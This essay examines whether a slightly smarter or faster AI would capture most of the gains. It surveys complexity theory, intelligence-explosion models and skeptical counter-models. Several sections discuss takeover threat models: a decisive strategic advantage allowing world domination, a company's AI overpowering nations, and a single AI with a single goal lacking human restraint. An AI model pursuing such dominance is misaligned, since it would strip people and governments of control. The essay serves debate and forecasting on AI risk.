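# Would a smarter AI take a disproportionate share of the gains? Intelligence, speed and winner-take-all outcomes

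## What it means for intelligence to pay more than proportionally

Returns to intelligence are what an agent gains when its ability to solve problems rises. They are proportional when a 10% advantage in ability brings a 10% advantage in gains, and disproportionate when it brings a much larger one. The extreme case is winner-take-all, where the best or first competitor collects all or nearly all of the prize. Forecasters of advanced AI disagree about what would happen if one system became somewhat smarter or faster than its rivals. Some expect it to take nearly everything, some expect hard problems to keep its gains small, and some think knowledge, access and resources matter more than intelligence.

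Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how hard a problem is with how much a better solver gains over a rival. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates this mistake with a fable in which two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, debate whether a far more intelligent "transworm" could exist and whether it would matter. The sceptic argues that finding the best route through a maze is exponentially difficult, so a worm with a thousand neurons would use more than three times the metabolic energy and solve mazes only slightly better. The other worm replies that this is "a statement about mazes, not about comparing maze-solvers". A transworm might run the same mazes a hundred times faster. Even if it were only twice as fast, it might reach the rotting food first and eat all of it, so its advantage in food would be more than twofold.

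Crawlviati makes two separate points, one about ability and one about how food is distributed. The fable shows that Slimeplicius's argument needs more premises than the mathematics supplies, though it cannot establish that either point holds for real worms, let alone for AI. We need some vocabulary from computer science to find the missing premises.

### How difficulty grows

Computational complexity theory studies the resources, chiefly time and memory, needed to solve problems. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes its central question as how those resources grow with the size of the problem, written as n. For a maze, n could be the number of junctions. Doubling n doubles the work if growth is linear and quadruples it if growth is quadratic (n^2). If growth is exponential (2^n), adding a single junction doubles the work.

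| Size n | Linear: n steps | Quadratic: n^2 steps | Exponential: 2^n steps | Time for 2^n steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | about 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 | 60 | 3,600 | about 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |

Linear and quadratic growth are both polynomial, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds the number of steps. Theorists call a polynomial-time algorithm (a step-by-step method) efficient and an exponential one inefficient. These labels are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as n grows without limit. Formally, a running time T(n) is O(f(n)) if there are positive constants c and n0 such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n from n0 upwards. Because c can be any positive constant, an algorithm keeps the same label when it runs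 on a computer a thousand times faster. Because the bound only has to hold from n0 upwards, the label can be wrong about every smaller problem, and n0 can be enormous. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000, although the first is exponential and the second polynomial. The exponential algorithm becomes the slower one only when n reaches roughly 31 trillion.

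P is, roughly, the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) gives sorting a list and finding the shortest path through a network as examples. A real maze is therefore easy to solve with a map, so the exponential maze in the worm example is an assumption. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may take an afternoon to fill in but a few seconds to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

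As of late November 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP, but *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe the two differ. If they do, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer or takes more than polynomial time on some inputs (Roughgarden, 2020, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*). People often shorten this to "NP-hard problems take exponential time", but that doesn't follow, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The best-known conjecture that some of these problems do take exponential time is the exponential-time hypothesis, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it is false, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported.

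Most complexity theorems describe the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, and typical inputs can be far easier. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places, is NP-hard. Yet between December 2024 and March 2025, William Cook and three colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The team used one program to find an extremely good tour and a second to prove that no reordering would save even one second, without checking the tours one at a time.

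A solver with a better worst-case guarantee can be slower in practice. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of linear constraints, takes exponential time on inputs that Klee and Minty constructed in 1972, while the ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time on every input. Yet Roughgarden notes that the ellipsoid method cannot compete in practice with simplex, which routinely handles millions of variables.

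### Faster and better

Crawlviati's transworm has a speed advantage, which means it does the same thinking in less time. A quality advantage means thinking better, for instance by finding a method that the rival lacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he was considering machines far beyond human level. On the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* describes a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. In the same wiki, *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

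Extra speed divides the running time by a constant, whereas a better method can change how quickly the running time grows with the size of the problem, n. Suppose one solver is a thousand times faster but knows only a quadratic method, while its slower rival has a linear one. They tie at n = 1,000. The faster machine finishes first on smaller problems, but the slower one finishes first on anything larger, and at n = 1,000,000 it finishes a thousand times sooner. Which solver is better therefore depends on the size of the problem.

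### Four links from computing power to later power

Branwen reconstructs the sceptical argument in eight steps, of which the middle ones matter most. Hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones. Slightly larger solutions earn slightly greater rewards, and slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. Branwen grants that the conclusion follows but rejects the premises. The reconstruction is useful even to readers who don't accept all of those rejections, because it shows how many different claims the argument contains. Computing power has to turn into problem-solving performance, performance into victory over a rival, victory into reward, and reward now into power later. The returns at each link can be less than proportional, proportional or more than proportional to the input, regardless of the returns at the others.

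The first link is between computing power and performance, and the returns depend on the problem. If the number of steps available to a solver doubles from 2^30, or about a billion, the largest linear problem it can handle also doubles in size. The largest quadratic problem grows by 41%, from 32,768 to 46,340, and the largest exponential problem grows from 30 to 31. A deadline can make the returns more than proportional. Branwen quotes an example from the computer scientists Lipton and Regan, in which a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless because it takes a week to compute. A computer eight times faster would finish the forecast in 21 hours, soon enough for it to be usable.

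Even in the exponential case, whether a faster worm is "only slightly better" depends on the measure. Doubling a worm's speed adds 3% to the size of the largest maze it can finish in an hour, but it also halves the time the worm needs for any given maze. Slimeplicius has the first measure in mind and Crawlviati the second, and both have the arithmetic right. In a race, the second measure is the relevant one because both worms run the same maze.

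Performance turns into victories along a curve of its own. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. For a player who is d points ahead,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 64%. Those first 100 points add 14 percentage points to an even match. Another 100 on top of a 400-point lead add only about four, since nobody can score more than 100%. Other contests behave quite differently. If two runners' times never vary, the faster one wins every race, however thin the margin. If two people play noughts and crosses without error, every game is a draw and further intelligence changes nothing.

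The word "proportional" is also hard to apply to Elo ratings. Their zero point is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,200 is not 10% better than one rated 2,000 in any useful sense. Speed has a true zero, so "twice as fast" has a definite meaning, but most measures of quality are more like Elo. The claim that a 10% smarter AI would gain 10% more is therefore meaningless until someone specifies a scale for intelligence.

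The value of winning depends on how the rewards are divided. Suppose one worm is twice as fast as another and there are 90 crumbs to eat. If the crumbs are scattered and each worm eats what it finds, they split them 60 to 30, in proportion to speed. If the faster worm is full after 50, the slower one gets the other 40. If all 90 are in one heap at the end of the maze and the first worm to arrive eats them all, the faster worm gets 90 and the slower one gets none. The worms are the same in all three cases, and we could not work out which reward rule applies from a theorem about mazes.

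A winner can also build a small edge into a large one by turning each reward into more ability for the next round, though it may soon lose that edge if its discoveries leak to everyone else. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough to allow complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter about the idea, points out that an AI could surpass the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still lack this advantage, because its copies might be working for many different owners. In the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that new technologies usually spread through the whole world. A small group with a technological lead will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its lead is big enough to outweigh the difference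 in size.

Each link's output is the next link's input, so their effects multiply. In a rough model, multiplying a link's input by x multiplies its output by x^k. Returns at that link are diminishing if k is below 1, proportional if k is 1, and disproportionate if k is above 1. The exponent for the whole chain is the product of the four links' exponents. If the exponent is 0.5 at the first link, as for a quadratic problem, and 1 at the others, 10% more computing power yields about 5% more power later. If the reward link's exponent is 3 instead of 1, the same 10% yields about 15%.

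Exponential problems lower the chain's overall exponent much more. Measured by the size of problem solved, their exponent at a budget of a billion steps is only about 0.05, so the other three links would together need an exponent of about 21 for the whole chain to be proportional. An exponent that high is unlikely in a market where buyers divide their purchases among products of nearly equal quality. But a race for a single heap of food can more than make up for the low exponent, because the payoff jumps from nothing to everything as soon as one competitor gets slightly ahead, which is too steep for any finite exponent to describe.

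Branwen thinks that evolution has already produced a chain of this mixed kind. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it would be hard to argue that it is 284 times as intelligent. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat, and again each extra neuron seems to have added less intelligence than the one before. Yet humans have remade the planet and driven many other species to extinction. The example shows that diminishing returns at the first link are compatible with enormous consequences at the last. It is weaker evidence that brainpower made the difference, because elephants have 267 billion neurons and have had no comparable effect. Branwen attributes much of that number to the demands of a large body. That may be right, but it would make neuron count a poor measure of ability.

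## The case that the smartest AI would take most of the gains

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design one better than itself. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

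Good compared a machine with people. Later writers have also asked what would happen between the best AI and the next best, or between the companies and states that own them. The argument below combines these writers' points, though none of them states all of it.

1. Small edges decide contests, so a slightly better competitor can win most of what is at stake.
2. Edges accumulate over many decisions and many contests.
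3. Whoever has one capable AI can copy it, speed it up and run it in large numbers, as far as the hardware allows.
4. An AI's owner, or the AI itself, can reinvest its gains in more capability.
5. Rivals can neither copy the leader's advances nor stop the leader in time.
6. Therefore a modest lead can become dominance.

Good's argument relies on reinvestment, as does the AI theorist Yudkowsky's in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds an account of why rivals might not catch up in time. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner relies on numbers and a head start. He describes billions of automated scientists working day and night, and holds that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage. Branwen's argument assumes the least, because copying alone is enough to rebut the sceptic's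 conclusion that AI can have only small effects. Software emulations of human brains would be no better than people at any algorithm, yet a world that could run billions of them would be very different. Branwen's conclusion is weaker than the sixth step, because it does not establish that any one owner of the copies would get ahead of the others.

### Small edges among people

Branwen's examples of small edges include a horse that wins by a fraction of a second and a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes. If such a company takes in $100 million and spends $97 million, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit by 32%, from $3 million to $3.97 million. This return is disproportionate, but it lasts only until competitors make the same saving, and it doesn't give the company the whole market.

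Branwen makes a more ambitious argument from differences among people, holding that the absolute range of human intelligence is very small. Reaction times differ little, people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, and researchers have trouble finding neurological differences with brain imaging. Yet these small differences in intelligence help to determine who gets rich, who does leading research and who enters an elite university. Intelligence may have little effect on any one decision, but over a lifetime luck starts to cancel out and the advantage of higher intelligence remains.

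Most of the evidence for this is correlational, so it doesn't show how much intelligence itself contributes. Children who score well on tests may also have had healthier childhoods, richer parents or better schools. Yudkowsky raises the same problem about the correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, since better childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could increase both. It would still be surprising if intelligence had no effect of its own on a scientific career.

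It is even harder to establish that the gains are disproportionate. A correlation has no units, so the correlation between intelligence and income would stay the same if every gap in income became ten times wider. Intelligence also has no agreed scale, which makes it hard to say whether a gap in ability is small. Someone who can repeat seven digits backwards manages more than twice as many as someone who can repeat three, which is not a narrow range. Elite universities also admit applicants by rank, so some of the difference in outcomes comes from that rule.

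### Humans and other apes

The comparison with apes avoids some of these problems because the difference in power is so large. Bostrom's essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's dominance to its brains, since our muscles and teeth are nothing special. The Oxford Martin School's 2014 summary of his later book, also titled *Superintelligence*, applies this to AI. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and our fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

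The comparison is striking because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar. According to Yudkowsky, a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same gross anatomy, a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of smaller changes. He infers that most of the difference lies in better algorithms, and that going from ape to human did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware.

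Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking no longer helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, the brain should have shrunk and used less energy. Instead it grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy for most of that time. Yudkowsky admits that this reveals very little about the size of the returns. But it does count against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

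The main objection is that nobody reaches the Moon or harnesses electricity alone. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets humans pool what they learn and pass it on. The more that population, writing and accumulated knowledge explain our success, the less individual brains explain it. And if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, our ancestors already crossed it, so a smarter AI couldn't cross it again to gain the advantage over us that we gained over apes.

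Yudkowsky states this objection and gives two replies. First, the causes depend on each other, because chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Second, humans may be only just past the threshold. We share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. Bostrom likewise points out that every new copy of an AI can start with everything its predecessors knew, whereas each human has to learn it again.

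The value of better knowledge sharing is uncertain. Yudkowsky concedes that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. But he notes that the printing press seems to have brought very large returns, even though it came long after speech and writing. He also accepts that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain.

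For rival AIs, the more important question is whether knowledge moves between them. Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading nation has not left all the others behind because knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans did leave the other apes behind, because improvements to human brains were genetic and never reached chimpanzees. AI developers would resemble humans and chimpanzees if their systems were too secret or too different to exchange improvements, and nations if they traded or stole them. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first outcome, mainly because he expected the returns on reinvestment to be so large that other factors hardly mattered.

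Easy copying strengthens the dominance argument by letting a leader's AIs share everything they learn, but weakens it by letting a thief take everything at once. Aschenbrenner thinks that China could steal American algorithms or a finished system, and that the US would give up its lead through poor security. The comparison between humans and apes also shows only that a brain four times as large, with better algorithms, can lead to dominance. It leaves open whether a 10% difference in intelligence would.

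### Copies and numbers

Branwen observes that humanity has to draw on millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more to produce a world-champion Go player. The owner of the Go program AlphaZero can produce another champion by copying a file. The copies may also work together better than people do. Yudkowsky gives the example of a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played individually, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. A team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill to every member and merged what each found. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence.

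He also thinks that human science gains remarkably little from additional scientists, which he blames mostly on bureaucracy and the difficulty of communicating. If he is right, AIs could avoid much of the waste. But he also considers another explanation, that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, so a field needs time more than it needs people. In that case, a million copies of an AI would also have to wait for the earlier discoveries, although they might make them faster.

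The ease of copying AI is a good reason to expect AI as a whole to be powerful and its owners to overwhelm people who have none, but a much weaker reason to expect the smartest AI to overwhelm the second smartest. If two companies have equally capable AIs and one has 10% more chips, it can run about 10% more copies. If one company's AI needs 10% less computing power for the same work, that company can do about 11% more work with the same chips. A better AI gives its owner a more than proportional advantage only if it can do something that no number of the rival's copies can do, or if the owner uses the extra work to improve the AI further.

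### What reinvestment has to achieve

Yudkowsky explains reinvestment with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. If that figure is below one, the reaction dies out. In Chicago it was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. For AI, the corresponding figure is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If the figure is 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to half a unit more, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. If it is 0.9, the total is ten. If it is one or above, the total keeps growing until the AI runs out of something it needs, such as chips or possible improvements.

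Yudkowsky expects a figure well above one. Evolution improved our ancestors' brains without each step taking longer than the last, and he thinks the psychology of human error shows that our minds are far from the best possible design. People also made all of their progress without being able to use it to build better brains for themselves, while an AI could rewrite its own software or move to more hardware.

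Even if this is right, the leader may not pull away, because the runner-up can reinvest too. If two AIs cannot copy each other and have abilities of 1 and 1.1, whether the more able one pulls away depends on how quickly an AI's rate of improvement rises with its ability.

| Rate of improvement is equal to | Time passed | Weaker AI reaches | Stronger AI reaches | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of ability | 10 | 36 | 36.6 | 1.6% |
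| ability | 10 | 22,026 | 24,229 | 10% |
| ability squared | 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 1,000% |

In the middle row, both AIs grow explosively by any ordinary standard, yet the lead is still 10% at the end. Reinvestment turns a modest lead into a huge one only if the rate of improvement rises more than proportionally with ability, or if the leader has another advantage that makes it grow faster. Bostrom's book includes an illustrative model of the accelerating kind, in which an AI that has been doubling in capability every 18 months starts to contribute seriously to its own design. It then doubles again in seven and a half months and has grown a thousandfold after just under 18. Nobody knows which row describes real AI research.

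### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

A rival on the same curve reaches the same level a little later, so a leader has to use its advantage before then. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on how the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence compares with the leader's head start. In Katja Grace's summary of his historical examples, leading projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, possibly without any of them getting far ahead.

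Bostrom's most instructive example is an intermediate case in which one project is six months ahead and the transition takes a year. An AI needs nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The lead stays at six months throughout, but when the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, its rival's AI still depends mainly on human researchers and will not reach the nine-month point until month 15.

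The AI forecaster Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, applies this reasoning to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which she describes as having been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If capability doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead has AI that is 41% more capable than its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes its AI about 90 times as capable. Cotra sees a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's, though she stresses that this depends on the speed of the transition. Governments might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against it, or the company might keep it private and develop weapons. Among other remedies, Cotra favours making companies sell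 any model they use internally, so that the leader would not have exclusive access.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. A coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be as decisive as the coalition's, he argues, and perhaps a lead of months would be enough if the transition were fast enough. The analogy depends on that tenfold compression, and the war provides no evidence for it. The coalition's victory also fell short of complete domination, since Iraq's government stayed in power for another 12 years.

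Rivals also have time to imitate the leader, and Bostrom accepts that this usually narrows the lead. But a developer that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to use them. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who gets shelter from the rider in front only by staying close. An AI project might also keep its secrets better than a human organisation, because it might have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire away.

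In Grace's notes, Christiano also estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. For a company that spends $100 billion, the same arithmetic gives a factor of 100, which is far less reassuring. A commenter, diegocaleiro, objects that even this requirement is too high, because a project could dominate by overpowering armies or by stealing, without outproducing anyone. Christiano replies that governments are more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company is to rob the world without serious repercussions.

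Finally, such an advantage would bring its holder most of the gains only if the holder used it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to stop any other country from becoming one. He suggests several reasons why human organisations hold back, including aversion to risk, moral objections, economic cost, and the fear that some members of a winning group will turn on the others. A single AI with a single goal might have none of these reasons. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of the upper extreme of human intelligence, was among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike, but the US government did not take the advice.

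## The case that hard problems keep the gains small

Several writers doubt that an AI's rate of improvement would rise more than proportionally with its ability, because designing a better mind is a hard problem. Most of them were arguing against an intelligence explosion and said little about competition between the best AI and the second best. But their models also apply to rivals, and in most of the models a lead shrinks.

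### From hard problems to small consequences

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, argued in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, a 2018 Scientific American essay about jobs, that better computers have created more work for people. Computers have become a billion times more capable since the 1960s, yet NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber the people who did its calculations by hand. Each improvement made new problems worth attempting, and people had to work out how to solve them. Myhrvold expected this work never to run out, because theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers.

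But a problem that is hard for every computer is also hard for people, so its hardness gives them no advantage. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that chess and Go are hard in the same formal sense, and Myhrvold himself cites them as games that machines play at superhuman level. By 2025 Myhrvold was emphasising a different obstacle. According to Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025), he expected human-level AI to arrive but thought it needed at least one more "miracle", the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason about it. Complexity theory has no bearing on whether such missing ideas will be found.

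Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory, relies on hardness more directly in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas the definition of hardness covers every possible method of solving a problem, however clever the solver. Hard problems therefore limit any AI just as they limit us. Engineers could create more such limits, as cryptographers do when they design a code that nobody can read without either the key or the solution to a hard problem.

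An AI may be able to get around these limits. Nobody has proved that the problems behind everyday cryptography are hard, and attackers often don't need to solve them. Branwen lists methods from leaked US National Security Agency files, including intercepting computers in the post to implant hardware, tapping private cables and stealing keys. The limits also apply to every competitor, so they don't determine how far one AI can get ahead of another within them.

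Getting from hardness to small gains takes several more premises, which Branwen sets out in an eight-step reconstruction of the sceptics' argument.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems. | Theorems classify the general problems. That real tasks are equally hard is a claim about the world. |
| 2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. | Mathematics, if P and NP differ and the agent needs exact answers on the hardest inputs. How small is "small" depends on the agent. |
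| 3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems. | Arithmetic, if all agents use similar exponential methods and have similar computing power. Otherwise, a claim about the agents. |
| 4. Solving slightly larger problems earns only slightly greater rewards. | A claim about the world. |
| 5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. | A claim about the world. |
| 6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences. | Logic, from steps 1 to 5. |
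| 7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together. | A claim about the world, including the number of AIs. |
| 8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences. | Logic, from steps 6 and 7. |

Mathematics helps with the first three steps, but only with assumptions about the tasks and the agents. The claims about rewards, consequences and numbers need a different kind of evidence. Branwen considers each of the first five steps questionable or false, and the ease of copying AI counts against the seventh.

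### Naam's successor machines

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam applies the argument to AI design by analogy with chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but exact chemical calculations are still impractical for anything with more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest and least accurate approximations, the work grows as the square of the system's size. Naam supposes that designing intelligence is similar, so a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design.

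In the original 2014 version, which Branwen quotes, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the team is at level 1, the AI is at level 2 and can do twice as much work. But because difficulty grows as the square of the level, twice the work would produce a successor at only level √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

Branwen replies that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. The figure also conflicts with Naam's own premise. If a team at level 1 has built a machine at level 2, then one team's worth of work is enough for level 2, and twice that work is enough for level 2√2, or 2.83. Naam's revised essay has this result, with a successor about 40% more intelligent than its designer. The next gains another 19%, and the series levels off at double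 the designer's intelligence.

In this version, a designer at level I produces a successor at level √(4I), so the levels approach 4 but never pass it. But the ceiling also depends on the assumption that every AI does one fixed round of work and starts the design from scratch. If each AI can build on the work already done, the ceiling disappears.

| Assumption | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | In the long run |
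|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty grows as the square; each AI starts from scratch | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | Never passes 4 |
| Difficulty grows as the square; each AI builds on earlier work | 2 | 3.46 | 5.08 | 6.80 | Gains approach 2 levels a round |
| Difficulty grows linearly; each AI starts from scratch | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Doubles every round |

Naam is right that intelligence doesn't take off in either of the first two rows. Only the idea that a fixed amount of work produces smaller and smaller improvements survives the objections. If the work needed to reach a level is the square of that level, the first 100 units of work reach level 10, the next 100 reach 14.1 and the next 100 reach 17.3. Branwen accepts this, but sees no reason for the amount of work to stay fixed when an AI could obtain more computers. Even in the first row, doubling the work each AI can do would raise the ceiling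 from 4 to 8.

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gets the same steady growth as in the second row from Bostrom's own equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is "optimisation power", the effort put into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the AI finds the easiest improvements first, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Benthall doesn't consider this decisive, since it shows only what would happen if recalcitrance rose. If two rivals started at levels 11 and 10 and both grew by the same fixed amount each year, the gap between them would stay at 1, and the leader's 10% advantage would shrink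 to 1% by the time the follower reached 100.

Slow improvement could still transform the world. The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that there will be no sudden explosion. In his example, an AI needs 10,000 computers to run and 12 hours to train and test each possible improvement, so trying 1,000 improvements would take 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI will need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Ten thousand of those newer computers could then run 10,000 copies of the AI, none smarter than the first.

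### Felten's slow growth

In a January 2018 blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten found no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to reach infinity in a finite time. In his next post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, he argued that growth might not even be exponential. His main evidence was chess, where exponential growth in computing power and similar progress in algorithms had brought only a linear rise in Elo ratings.

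Felten then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess. Multiplying a machine's intelligence by ten would then add only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer, so intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k · log(I)

Intelligence rises roughly as T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. With natural logarithms and k = 1, a machine that starts with an intelligence of 10 takes 24 units of time to reach 100, another 147 to reach 1,000 and about 1,070 more to reach 10,000. By then it is a thousand times as intelligent as when it started but is improving only four times as fast. A rival that started at 11, with a 10% lead, would be only 0.3% ahead when the first machine reached 1,000.

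Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, though he writes that "we can't know for sure". He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion.

The model also depends on how we measure skill. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten concedes that chess programs have improved exponentially if we exponentiate their Elo ratings, and that this scale makes the same predictions about who wins. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it and sort players into classes 200 points wide. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, treats the exponentiated scale as more fundamental because the ratio of two players' strengths on it gives the odds that one beats the other.

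How fast AI will improve depends on how an extra point of design skill affects the rate of progress, not on which rating scale chess officials prefer. If each point adds a fixed amount to the rate, Felten's slow growth follows. If each point multiplies the rate, growth can be exponential or faster, and the chess record is compatible with both.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten gives a separate reason to expect small gains on tasks such as recognising images. If a right answer is worth a dollar and a wrong one nothing, an AI that errs 2% of the time earns 98 cents per question and one that errs 1% of the time earns 99. Halving the errors is a large technical improvement but adds only about 1% to the value. Felten admits that the model is too simple, because better answers might make other tasks possible or lead people to use the system more. The model also leaves out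 competition. For example, a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems might buy only the more accurate one.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Naam also points to a feedback loop that already exists. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help design the next generation. This never produced an explosion, because the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. But doubling at regular intervals is exponential growth, which is much faster than the growth in Naam's model. Chipmakers sustained that pace partly by putting far more people and money into research.

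The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, each doubling of chip capacity took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

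Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that they would cope better than people with one cause of the decline, the growing stock of knowledge that researchers have to master. But they would still make the easy discoveries first.

The semiconductor figures don't show that progress would slow down if AIs did the research. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled more than 21 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If AIs did all the research and twice as many of them could run after each doubling, the available effort would double while the required effort rose by about 14%, so progress would speed up.

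*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general version of this comparison, which economists have adapted from models of growth. If A is the efficiency of AI and the computing power available stays fixed, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. In the semiconductor record, β comes to about a fifth of λ. That is far from proof of an explosion, because chip research may be a poor guide to AI research. The same paper shows that no finite record can settle the matter without strong assumptions, since later growth can make up for earlier slowness, or fail to continue.

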